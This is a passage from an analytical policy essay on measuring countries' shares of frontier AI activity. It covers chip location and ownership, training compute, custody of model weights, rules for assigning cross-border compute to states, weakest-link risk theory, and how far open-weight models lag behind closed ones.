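OpenAI's share is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which is the source of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents above. Its share depends on how many chips were running worldwide. Chip makers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents, but some were still in boxes or half-built data centres. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI had just over 10% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and OpenAI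 had about 14%. Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 15%.

The evidence for the other developers is weaker. Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100-equivalents, an estimate based partly on an internal OpenAI memo about Anthropic and partly on an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 500,000. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000. Together with OpenAI, these two had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI chips. Google and Meta own about a third of the world total, but they also use AI chips to choose advertisements and videos, and Google rents many to customers. If their frontier laboratories get roughly half of that third, or about 15% of the world total, the five developers together have somewhat less than half of the world's chips.

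The remainder goes to smaller developers, to running open-weight models, and to AI for images, biology and recommendations, among other things. Total chips are therefore a loose proxy for frontier activity. Suppose that American frontier developers use 40% of the world's chips, Chinese ones use 5%, and no other country has a frontier developer. (The figure for China is invented, since Epoch AI's estimate covers only the five American-owned developers.) The United States would then have 89% of frontier use, China 11%, and the rest of the world none. Using all chips as the proxy would give the rest of the world 18%.

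Still, a decent argument for counting all chips is that a chip used to recommend videos today could be training a frontier model next month, and the change may need only a contract. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. An index based on frontier use would have to track every such deal, and most are private. Counting all chips avoids this problem because it measures what a country's data centres could do if their owners chose.

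The two measures may also converge. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers started with 20% of the world total and this gap in growth rates persisted, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth could last without drastic changes to the economy.

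### Models and training compute

An index could also count notable AI models instead of chips. Stanford HAI reports that American organisations released 50 in 2025, Chinese organisations 30 and South Korean organisations 5. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The United States therefore had 56% of the listed models and China 34%, a much larger share for China than in any of the chip figures.

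The count comes from a database for which Epoch AI's staff select models that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. A model can qualify without being near the frontier, and three of the 2025 models came from the University of Illinois. The count gives every model the same weight, however much compute it took to train. It also includes a model under every country where an author's institution is based, so an international project can count twice. The single British model suggests that the database credits most of Google DeepMind's work to the United States, although the laboratory is in London.

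Weighting each model by its training compute accounts for differences in size. Poleg's calculation, mentioned earlier, does this with the same database, using data up to August 2026, and splits each multinational model equally among its countries. Countries other than the United States and China get a tiny share, which fits the impression that most of their notable models are small.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. One method works from the hardware:

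training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × training time × fraction of that speed achieved

A hypothetical training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% of full speed, would use about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated from the number of calculations that a model of known size must make to process a known amount of training data. When neither method is possible, Epoch AI may infer training compute by comparing the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose training compute is known.

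These methods all become less accurate as companies disclose less about their models. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most demanding models. Stanford HAI adds that the comparison between American and Chinese training compute can't be fully substantiated for recent years. Poleg's calculation leaves out any model without a compute estimate, which could include the largest training run in the world. Because the most secretive developers are mainly American, the calculation probably understates the American share.

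Training compute has another limit as a measure of exposure, because it counts toward the developer's country wherever the chips were. It also leaves out use after training, so a model that millions of people use for two years adds no more to the total than an unused model that took the same compute to train.

### Counting frontier developers

The simplest measure, the number of frontier developers with headquarters in each country, is also the easiest to skew. Stanford HAI's list of the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025 includes eight Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and six American ones. China leads by that count, but the six American companies released 48 models, 19 of them from OpenAI, while the eight Chinese companies released 28.

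A stricter list, the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, has nine companies, of which five have American owners, three are from China and one is from France. If each company counts equally, France gets an exposure share of 11%, slightly more than China's share of the world's chips. The United States has all five of the developers that Epoch AI thinks had the most computing power at the end of 2025.

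So the result depends almost entirely on where the frontier begins. No organisation seems to publish an up-to-date ranking of frontier developers by headquarters, and anyone making one in late 2026 would have to choose whether to rank them by computing power or model quality. Epoch AI warns that its five developers do not necessarily have the best models. Rankings by computing power also change quickly. OpenAI probably led Anthropic by a wide margin at the end of 2025, but in the following months Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity and rented Colossus 1.

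Whether a country has any frontier developers is more useful to an index than how many it has. If a frontier developer has its headquarters in a country, that country's legislature can usually regulate the people who decide what to train and when to release it. A yes-or-no indicator records this without treating each of the nine companies as an equal share of the world's risk.

### Custody of model weights

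Many data centres besides the one where a model was trained may hold a copy of its weights. Chips need the weights in their memory to answer a user's question, so each data centre that serves the model needs its own copy. Developers with many users serve them from many sites, because no single site has enough spare chips and because distance slows the replies.

Cloud companies spread copies of the weights further. Epoch AI notes that hyperscalers offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others directly to their own cloud customers. The chips they use to serve OpenAI's models may add about 25% to OpenAI's total computing power, with 50% as an upper bound. On the central guess of 25%, other companies have operational control of about a fifth of the computing power devoted to OpenAI's models.

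There doesn't seem to be any public register of these copies. A list of sites would help thieves and show competitors where a company has capacity. It would also be hard to keep accurate, because an operator can copy or delete the weights within a working day. Customs records don't help locate a computer file. Stanford HAI puts the largest reported models at about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

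An index-maker has to rely on indirect evidence, and the best of it concerns large data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find these sites for its database through company announcements, news and social media, then estimate their capacity from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. Coverage is improving fast. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the database had just over 60 sites, with about 27% of the world's AI computing power, and that only three of the sites were in China. By September it had 86 sites, with 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

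The sites in the database have 44% of computing power but may hold a much smaller share of the copies of model weights. The database covers giant sites best, and a modest data centre that serves one region needs the same complete set of weights as a giant one. Some listed sites may also hold no frontier model, because they run other software such as recommendation systems. Researchers can sometimes use the tenant's name to judge whether a site is likely to hold one. Cloud companies also tell customers which models are available in which regions, which shows roughly where users can reach a model but not which building holds the copy.

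Some developers publish the level of security they aim for in protecting their weights. These statements help readers judge a different part of custody, which is whether the holder of a copy can keep it safe. But they describe the developer's intentions and may give little information about security at a cloud company's data center in another country. Outsiders also usually can't check them.

Custody of a model also can't be divided among countries the way chips can. If three countries host 90%, 9% and 1% of the chips that serve a restricted model, a thief who breaks into the site in the third country still gets the whole model. Giving that country 1% of the custody would be misleading, and giving each country a third would be arbitrary. It would be more sensible to count the restricted frontier models each state is known to host, leaving out open-weight models, and to write "unknown" where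 evidence is lacking, since readers could take a zero to mean that somebody had looked and found none.

Governments could get better information than any outside researcher by requiring developers to report, in confidence, every country where they or their cloud partners store restricted weights. An index could then list the number of models per country without naming the sites.

| Measure | Latest figure | Coverage | Date | Main error |
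|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by location | United States 72%, China about 10% | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | October 2026 | Customs records lose sight of re-exported chips |
| Chips by owner | Five American companies 71%, Chinese companies just over 5% | Main chip makers' sales, with many smaller buyers in one group | End of 2025 | Ignores location and leaves out smuggled and rented chips |
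| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Public allegations and press reports, scaled up | End of 2025 | Detection rate is largely a guess |
| Frontier use | OpenAI 10–15%, top five developers probably under half | Five American-owned developers | End of 2025 | Google's and Meta's internal use is uncertain |
| Notable models | United States 50, China 30, South Korea 5 | Epoch AI's selection of models | 2025 | Counts small and large models alike |
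| Training compute | United States and China nearly all | Models with a compute estimate | August 2026 | Undisclosed models drop out |
| Developers by headquarters | American share from 56% to 100% | Lists of nine and five companies | July 2026 and end of 2025 | Depends on where the frontier begins |
| Custody of weights | No national shares available | 86 large sites with 44% of AI computing power | September 2026 | Known sites may hold no frontier weights, and unknown sites may hold them |

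## Which state should be charged when chips, operator and developer are in different countries?

A chip can be in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer from a third. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes one such case. The chips are in Norway, and a British company, Nscale, runs them for Spring, a Singaporean company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. An index has to charge this computing power to some state, which means counting it in that state's exposure share, and there are four candidates.

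### Territory and nationality

A state has jurisdiction over something when international law allows the state to make and apply rules about it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses the two grounds that matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens on its own soil and conduct that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Norway therefore has a territorial claim over the chips, while Britain can claim authority over Nscale and China over ByteDance.

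A company's nationality depends on the test used. Spring is Singaporean by place of incorporation but Chinese by ownership. American export rules also take ownership into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, explains in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company is elsewhere.

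A government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments can claim the same data centre, and that the result depends on each government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. Norwegian officials could enter the building and cut the power, but they couldn't tell what ByteDance was training by looking at the chips. British officials could order Nscale to hand over customer records, but if Norwegian law forbade that, Nscale would have to break one law or the other. The Chinese government could give orders to ByteDance's managers but couldn't seize the chips.

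Sometimes a state that is neither the host nor the developer's home has the most control. According to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, dropped a deal to use chips in an Indonesian data centre in November 2026, in the same week that the US government announced a new rule on remote access. Under that rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world have needed an American licence since 19 November if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

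The United States had this power over the deal because the chips contained American technology. *人工智能计算主权*, a paper on "compute sovereignty" from Oxford and Aalto universities, treats the nationality of the chip vendor as a separate level of control, alongside the chips' location and the nationality of the data centre's owner. But the vendor's nationality would be a poor basis for exposure shares. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, so charging the designer's country would assign nearly all exposure to the United States. This power belongs under legal reach, the share of frontier activity that a state's law binds.

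### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

Researchers who map the world's computing power usually credit it to the host state and pay less attention to the operator. Richardson, of the American research organisation RAND, and colleagues wanted to know how often the operator is foreign. In mid-2024 they asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres or supercomputers. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. After checking the entries by hand, they had 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They left out the United States because American jurisdiction there is obvious.

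They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. The percentages below are rounded, so the columns don't all add up to 100.

| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
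| Company from the host state (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unidentified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the total investment and more than half of the investment in projects with reported AI uses. A government that pays for a large AI data centre on its own soil may therefore have an American company running it. The paper puts foreign operators' share of the total value at about 53%, but this includes Chinese companies inside China. Without them, the share is about 49%.

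The American share of investment value is very uncertain because some operators are unidentified. It is 48% if none of them is American and 84% if all of them are. Among the projects with a known operator, it is about 75%.

Data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024. Sales of computing power double every nine months, so chips sold by that date make up only about an eighth of all those sold by late 2026. Including planned projects helps somewhat, but companies may have cancelled or changed those plans. Investment value is a loose proxy for computing power because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. Many projects also had no published value. Chinese data centres are probably underrepresented, which would make the American share too high. The search question may have lowered that share if it missed ordinary commercial sites, where American cloud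 companies are common.

The definition of an operator is also broad. The researchers' starting list includes Equinix, an American company that mostly rents out space for other companies' machines. Such a company can lock customers out of the building, but it has much less control over the chips than a cloud company that runs them.

Richardson and colleagues use their result to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim on either ground. They start from an estimate that 54% is on American soil and add the American-operated part of the rest:

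54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

With the 56% figure for AI projects, the American total is 80%. Epoch AI's newer chip data lead to a similar total. If 72% of AI computing power is in the United States and 18% is outside both the United States and China, and American companies operate 56% of that 18%, the American total is 82%. The share for the rest of the world apart from China drops from 18% to 8%. This calculation ignores chips in the United States that foreign companies operate.

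### Four rules and one training run

Suppose that a developer has its headquarters in state A and a research arm in state B. It trains a model on 100 units of computing power in state C, where a company from state D runs the data centre. There are at least four ways to assign the 100 units:

- The site rule charges C, where the chips are.
- The operator rule charges D, the home of the company that runs them.
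- The developer rule charges A, where the developer has its headquarters.
- The split rule divides the units among the four states in fixed fractions, here a quarter each. Poleg treated multinational models in much the same way.

This example uses invented control gaps of 40, 30, 80 and 50 for the four states to show how the choice affects the index. The last column is the sum of each state's units multiplied by its control gap.

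| Rule | A (developer) | B (research arm) | C (chips) | D (operator) | Total charged | Uncontrolled units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Operator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Developer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Equal split | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Every state with a claim | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 200 |

A does best under the site rule. However reckless its developer is, A's exposure share is zero as long as the developer trains abroad. For the same reason, the index would not change if A passed an excellent law on testing models before release. C is charged in full for the model, even if it had no contact with its designers. Under the developer rule, C is charged nothing, so the index gives it no reason to inspect the data centre or protect it from theft.

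B is charged nothing under every rule except the split. That is reasonable if the developer's research arm there has a dozen employees, but quite wrong if the arm designed the model and the headquarters in A only handles sales and tax. An equal split also has a loophole, because if the developer opens another small office in a fifth state, A's share drops from 25 to 20 percent although nothing important has changed. The index-maker can close this loophole by assigning the fractions to roles, for example half to the developer, a quarter to the site and a quarter to the operator.

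The choice of rule changes the world total as well as the ranking. The same training run leaves 40 uncontrolled units under the developer rule and 80 under the site rule. If a developer chooses to train in C because C's laws are weak, the world total therefore rises under the site rule but stays the same under the developer rule. If the developer moves its headquarters and leaves the chips where they are, only the developer rule reflects the change.

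None of these totals accounts for two states controlling the same run. If A's rules remove 60% of the danger and C's independently remove 20% of the rest, 32 units remain uncontrolled, fewer than under any of the four rules. It is doubtful that real controls are independent, since two governments may check for the same thing or each rely on the other to check.

An index double counts when it charges every state that has a claim in full, as in the last row of the table. Scaling the total back to 100% doesn't correct this. Suppose another developer trains on 100 units entirely within A. The cross-border run is then half of the world's computing but makes up 400 of the 500 units charged. After rescaling, A has 40% of the exposure and the other three states have 20% each. The equal split would give A 62.5% and the others 12.5% each.

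Mixing data sources can cause the same error. An index that takes the American share from ownership figures and everyone else's from customs records will count an American-owned data centre in Malaysia twice. Richardson and colleagues' 76% measures how far American claims extend. About 22 percentage points of it are machines in other countries, which have territorial claims to them, so the figure cannot go into a table of exposure shares that should add up to 100%.

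### Google DeepMind, the Gulf and Chinese developers abroad

Epoch AI presumes that Google DeepMind, in London, mostly uses the chips of its American parent, Alphabet, which also owns Google. Google has a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so if DeepMind gets half of that, it uses around 12% of the world total. A developer rule based on the laboratory's headquarters would charge all of this to the United Kingdom, giving it a larger exposure share than China. A rule based on the ultimate parent would charge it to the United States.

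There is a case for charging either Britain or the United States. British law binds the people in London who design the models, but Alphabet's management in California can overrule them or move their work elsewhere. Charging the ultimate parent's country seems better here, because the parent supplies the chips and sells the products. This rule also stops a company from changing its nationality in the index by setting up a subsidiary.

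For American-operated campuses in the Gulf, the site and operator rules charge different states. Under a plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The site rule charges the United Arab Emirates, while the operator and developer rules both charge the United States. Any rule should count only running capacity, because announced gigawatts are a poor guide to what exists. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

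Host governments know that having a data centre does not mean controlling it. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act, as described in Tech Policy Press, sets four levels of "sovereignty" with standards for European ownership as well as location. American companies have started selling "sovereign" data centres and cloud services to worried governments. A Stanford HAI brief found that these products can increase domestic control but often just rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that government-backed projects of this type accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and notes that companies, not states, appear to own most of them.

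The choice of rule probably matters most for China. TechSpot, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, in data centres that non-Chinese companies own and run. Industry insiders told the business magazine Caijing that many Chinese companies now "train abroad, run at home" because training needs more computing power than serving users does. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* explains that this was mostly legal in August 2026 because American rules covered shipments of chips but not their remote use. China's exposure share, if based on where the chips are, therefore leaves out some of the training of its most advanced models, which the index most needs to capture.

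The amounts are large enough to matter. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) describes an agreement for chips in Oracle data centres outside China. If each chip is only as powerful as an H100, the deal adds about 6% to the nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, and newer chips would add more. In July 2026 the White House's science and technology director accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disputed this, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). If the accusation is true, the site rule would charge Thailand for one of China's strongest models.

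| Case | Site rule | Operator rule | Developer rule (ultimate parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Wherever Google's chips are | United States | United States |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | United States | United States |
| ByteDance and Nscale | Norway | United Kingdom | China |
| Tencent and Oracle | Host states outside China | United States | China |

These arrangements may not last. Chinese companies were already hurrying to rent chips abroad before the November rule, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If Oracle has to replace Tencent with an American tenant, the developer rule will reassign 100,000 chips from China to the United States, while the counts under the site and operator rules will stay the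 same.

The developer rule is the hardest to apply, however, because companies don't like to name their customers. Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for an American stock market listing, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer, even though Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Invoices are also a poor guide. Caijing reports that about 22% of Nvidia's revenue goes through Singapore, but more than 99% of the equipment billed there ends up elsewhere.

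### How climate accounts deal with the same problem

Governments and researchers have two ways to charge countries for greenhouse gases. A territorial account charges each state for the emissions within its borders, and national inventories under the UN climate convention work this way. A consumption-based account charges the state whose residents use the goods:

consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

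Suppose that factories in state C emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 60 of them while making goods for state A, which has no factories. A territorial account assigns all 100 tonnes to C, while a consumption-based account assigns 40 to C and 60 to A. Both are correct. The territorial figure shows which government can order a factory to install cleaner equipment. The consumption figure shows whose purchases keep the factories running, and whether a country that reports falling emissions has moved its industry abroad. Adding A's 60 to C's 100 would count the same 60 tonnes twice.

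The site rule is a territorial account of computing power. The developer rule resembles a consumption-based account, in which Tencent imports computing power from Oracle's data centres much as a car maker imports steel. But a car maker usually has little control over how the steelworks operates, whereas a developer decides what its rented chips do. The developer's home government can also forbid a training run abroad by ordering the company not to carry it out. There is therefore a stronger case for charging the developer's state than for charging a country that imports steel.

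A full consumption-based account would pass the charge on to the countries of the people who use a model, since they are its final consumers. That could be useful for studying misuse, but it would hide the role of the few companies that decide what to train.

In their climate inventories, governments report hard-to-assign emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel separately and leave them out of their national totals. An AI index could likewise list computing power with an unknown operator or developer as "unassigned". Assigning it to the host state by default would make the table look complete, but the column would then count some computing power by operator or developer and some by location.

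### Which rule for which purpose?

The US government has no single rule and uses whichever test suits the problem it wants to solve. The remote-access part of its November regulation depends on where the customer is headquartered. The part on chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries starts with the chips' destination, because officials see a higher risk of smuggling there. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this part, subject to monthly reports.

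An index-maker can do the same. The site rule suits questions about physical security, smuggling and inspections, because the host state has the police and customs officers. The operator rule suits laws that make cloud companies check their customers. Richardson and colleagues cite earlier proposals that operators keep records, verify what developers say about their use of computing power, and enforce government rules. The developer rule is best for laws on training, testing and release, with the developer's nationality based on its ultimate parent company.

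Fixed fractions are hard to defend if they are arbitrary, but the index can take them from the regime score. Suppose that 60% of the score's points are for rules on developers, 25% for the security of data centres and 15% for the duties of cloud operators. The index would then charge 60 of the 100 units in the example to A, 25 to C and 15 to D, and compare each portion only with the laws that apply to it. If the earlier control gaps hold for those laws, the uncontrolled part is 24 + 20 + 7.5, or 51.5 units. The fractions add up to one, so nothing is counted twice, and anyone who objects to them has to argue about what good regulation consists of.

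This method needs three sets of data, and only the site figures cover most countries. If an index can use only one exposure share, the developer rule fits frontier AI best, because the developer makes the main decisions about a dangerous model. There are few enough frontier developers to look up each one's parent company, but estimates of how much computing power they use are still tentative. Until those estimates improve, the index can use chips by location as a substitute, provided it labels them as one.

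## Does a small share of compute mean a small share of the risk?

Whichever state an index assigns a chip to, multiplying the exposure share by the control gap assumes that risk rises in proportion to the share, roughly as car crashes rise with the amount of driving. If their laws are equally good, a state with 1% of the world's chips then accounts for 1/72 as much risk as the United States. But a catastrophe may take only one dangerous model, and a state with a very small share may have enough chips to train or run one.

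### The weakest-link argument

Economists have a theory for cases like this. A public good is something that benefits everybody whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air, and economists traditionally took its total amount to be the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules apply in some important cases. Under the weakest-link rule, the total is the smallest contribution anyone makes:

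X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The level of a public good depends on the largest contribution under the best-shot rule and on the smallest under the weakest-link rule. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* recounts Hirshleifer's classic example of a weakest link, an island where people build dykes against flooding. The water comes in over the lowest dyke, so the average height is irrelevant.

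Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods in a similar way. Some need only one country's effort, some depend on everyone's combined efforts, and some depend on the states that contribute the least. Reviewing the book, Anomaly (*Book Review*, 2009) writes that the world can manage climate change without the cooperation of Monaco and Montenegro, because they emit too little to affect the climate much, but that eradicating polio requires every country to cooperate, however small.

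Adding up countries' contributions makes sense if AI risk is like climate change, where the harm depends on total emissions. If AI risk is more like polio, which can spread again from any country where it survives, the index should use the lowest regime score. In the earlier example of three states scoring 60, 50 and 20, that would be 20 rather than the weighted average of 54.

Polio can circulate in any country, but developers can train a frontier model only in a country with chips. The weakest link is therefore the worst-controlled state among those capable of hosting a dangerous model. If the state scoring 20 lacked that capability, the weakest link would be the state scoring 50.

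Nor does the fact that one failure harms everybody make the minimum the right measure. Suppose that three capable states have independent chances of 1%, 1% and 10% of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) = 11.8%

which is almost the same as the sum of the three, 12%. The worst state dominates because its own chance is so high, but the other two still add to the total. If each state had a chance of 4%, there would be no weakest link at all.

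The minimum becomes a better guide when people can choose which country to operate in. A developer who wants to avoid safety tests, or a criminal who wants to run a stolen model, will look for a country that allows it. Stricter laws elsewhere may then only move the activity there. Chinese companies' use of rented chips in Southeast Asia suggests that training runs can move fairly easily, although those companies wanted chips, not weaker safety laws.

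*Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses an intermediate case, "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. AI risk probably fits this case, since only some dangerous activity can move to the most permissive state.

The theory is mildly encouraging about cooperation. Hirshleifer found that people's contributions fall less far short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, presumably because they cannot rely on others to make up for their own neglect. But countries also need the capacity to act. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help. That help was hard to finance, even though the global benefits were more than 400 times the costs. A state with several large data centres and no one qualified to inspect them may be in a similar position.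 Its low regime score would be a reason for other governments to offer inspectors and training.

### What 1% of the world's chips can do

Whether a small state is capable depends on how many chips it has, not on its percentage. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, so a 1% share is 200,000. Each can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, the same speed as in the earlier hypothetical run. The time they need for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California's law on frontier AI starts to apply, is:

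200,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days

At that speed the state could host 25 such runs a year, yet with a control gap of 80 it would add only 0.8 to the world total. A state with a much smaller share could do the same run more slowly. If the 191 states other than the United States and China divided their 18% of the world's computing power equally, each would have about 19,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the run in five months.

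The result changes little if we count only the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025. A 1% share would then be 120,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents, and the run would take 18 to 24 days.

It matters more that a country's chips are spread across different companies and buildings and are mostly busy with paying customers, while a large training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. But a developer could use fewer chips for longer. A tenth of the state's chips would finish the run in under five months.

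Some small shares are already concentrated in a few hands. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Even if each was only as powerful as an H100, together they would have 0.7% of the world's computing power, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. Megaspeed may never have had them all running at once, since Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. A share of 3% can sustain a frontier developer. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up about 3% of the world total, which it compares to what xAI had at the time.

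A fixed share of the world's compute also means more chips each year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued for another year, a state that kept its 1% share could finish the 10²⁶ run in four or five days.

However, the compute used in frontier training runs is also growing. Epoch AI reports growth of four- to fivefold a year, though its data on closed models is limited after early 2025. At that rate, in two years a run the size of today's largest will use only about 5% as much compute as the largest run then.

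The answer depends largely on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute ability or from its ability relative to defenders' models. If any model above a fixed level of ability can help somebody build a biological weapon, a state with 1% of the world's compute becomes more dangerous every year. If the main danger comes from models stronger than anything defenders have, the state's share of compute is a better guide to the risk than its number of chips. Which case applies may differ between threats. Software companies can use a stronger model to find and fix flaws before an attacker with a weaker one exploits them, but protection against a new pathogen takes vaccines and hospitals, which a stronger model can't supply quickly.

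### How dangerous models spread

A state may also get a dangerous model without the chips that its first developer needed, partly because training takes less compute as researchers find more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a quarter as much in two years. The average small state above could then train it in 38 days with its current chips.

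Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefits from computing power that somebody else paid for. The resulting model can be more capable than you would expect from its own training compute, and a legal threshold set in FLOP may not cover it.

Someone who steals a model doesn't have to train it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they take up 3 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 of them can hold the model, with a few more for working memory. That is 0.0002% of the world's computing power. Forty chips can serve only a limited number of users, but that is enough for a criminal group.

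Moonshot published this model's weights on 4 November 2026, so nobody has to steal them. How much such releases matter depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights their developers keep private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a public closed model, had first reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model had reached 368 by 3 December.

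Other comparisons give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public test questions. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far open-weight models lag.

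Cybersecurity ability is more relevant to catastrophic risk than general ability, and the best open-weight models seem to be further behind in it. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best one in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, while the closed leaders scored 171. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison was also made before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

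The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and closed ones that summer. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and had them attack simulated company networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. It was nearly seven months behind on the networks, although AISI considers that weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than short tasks. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

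A model can be months behind the best ones and still do damage. Software developers often publish a security fix before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help. If a victim visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop, so almost any country has enough computing power for it. The same approach failed against Chrome, though the researchers think better prompting or a stronger model could change that.

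### Which state should be charged for a model that anyone can download?

Until 4 November, the Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. After that, no government could recall the copies. AISI points out that the developer of a downloadable model also permanently loses control over its users.

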